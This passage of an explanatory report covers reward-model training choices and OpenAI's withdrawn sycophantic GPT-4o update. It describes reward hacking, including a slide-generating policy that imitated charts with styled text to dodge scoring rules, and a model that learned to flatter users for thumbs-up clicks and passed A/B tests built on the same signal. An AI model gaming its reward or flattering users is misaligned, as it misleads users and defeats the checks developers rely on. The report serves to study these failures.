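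Other developers use preference strength to choose training data. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, uses the plain loss, and its developers excluded pairs whose responses were nearly equal in quality because such pairs tend to introduce ambiguity. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) also keeps the plain loss for each pair and studies how to weight data from different sources.

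Software defaults encourage the same practice. TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, includes a reward model trainer. Its *Reward Modeling* page gives the plain loss as the objective, and the trainer fixes the number of output heads at one. The page also lists a "margin" among the quantities recorded during training, but this is the average score gap that the model achieves, so its presence in a training log doesn't mean that the developer trained with a margin loss.

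Developers can still use an offset margin by adding a column of margins to the dataset, according to the August 2026 version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which gives Llama 2's small margins as the example. Another option, off by default, adds Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of the two scores, with a recommended strength of 0.01.

Margins are more prominent in TRL's tools for training a policy directly on preference pairs, which include the hinge loss from SLiC, the squared loss from IPO, and SimPO with a margin of 1.375. The documentation shows which losses developers can easily use, but not how many developers use them.

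### Where other signals have replaced preference pairs

TRL now keeps its PPO trainer in an "experimental" part of the library. Its main reinforcement learning trainer uses GRPO and accepts any function that returns a reward, or several such functions at once. Hugging Face also offers GDPO for developers who combine rewards.

Much recent work on reasoning uses rewards from rules that check an answer against a known result. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that these rewards need little compute, are easy to interpret and are less open to reward hacking.

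Rules can't cover open-ended tasks, so developers of general-purpose models often combine reward signals. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a Chinese open-weight model, was trained with rules, human feedback and feedback from other models. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), was trained with rules and two kinds of reward model, one that scores the finished answer and a generative one that writes an evaluation. The developers consider the generative kind harder to exploit but more variable in its judgements.

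Preference data can still help train a generative reward model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), researchers at DeepSeek trained a model to write principles and critiques before scoring the outputs. They then used a rule to reward the model when its scores agreed with the recorded preference. This stage applies no ranking loss to the score gap, so there is no margin to set.

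Single-score models still have some advantages over generative judges. On JudgeBench, which tests judgements of difficult answers, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2 at its highest setting, ahead of the main Skywork-V2 model at 80.0. But the Skywork model did better on knowledge questions (76.6 against 67.5), and it produces a score without generating text.

Some developers use a learned score only when an answer fails a rule-based check. *BaseReward* (2025), a reward model for images and text, supports a hybrid in which an answer that matches the known result gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets σ(score). Training with this hybrid scored 0.6 to 7.6 points higher than training with the rule-based check alone on all nine reported measures.

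In this design, a wrong answer's reward depends on the scale of the scores. If a margin doubled a wrong answer's score from 2 to 4, its reward would rise from 0.88 to 0.98, almost as much as for a correct answer. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt also changes the rewards for its wrong answers, even though the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary.

Rules can also be exploited. The developers of *CogEvol* (2026), which generates slides and web pages for teaching, scored its slides with a weighted sum:

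reward = 0.6 × visual judge's score + 0.4 × rule score

Both scores run from 0 to 5. The visual judge is a model that sees only the rendered slide, while the rules check properties such as overlapping elements and the geometry of charts. The rules went through five versions, and each one fixed something the policy had just learned to exploit. The policy began to imitate charts with styled text, which the chart rules didn't cover. Avoiding a two-point deduction this way would raise the total by 0.8, and the visual judge's score would have to fall by 1.33 to cancel the gain. The developers added a penalty for fake charts.

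Some developers found that their evaluation software had sent the model a template instead of the user's topic, which exaggerated the gains from reinforcement learning. Developers who report only a rising score may have similar undetected errors.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of combined reward signals going wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI's short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave a much fuller account. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

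OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update included a signal from users' clicks, changes to the use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' clicks probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

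OpenAI's explanation is more tentative than Lambert's summary, in which the click signal overpowered the others. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change may have played a part. It published no comparison with a model trained without the click signal. It also did not disclose how it weighted the signals or what loss it used to train any reward model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the loss included a margin.

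Adding a new reward signal, such as clicks, can weaken the primary signal even if the primary signal keeps its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the click signal scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores 0.5 higher overall. Standardising the total shrinks the primary signal's contribution further. If the two signals are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 1.41, so each point of the primary signal adds only 0.71 to the standardised total.

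OpenAI released the update despite several layers of testing. None of the offline evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the update had added as a reward. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering users would therefore tend to do well in the test, just as a policy can score well on a gold reward model that shares the proxy's errors.

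OpenAI weighed its expert testers' doubts against the favourable test results, released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block future releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
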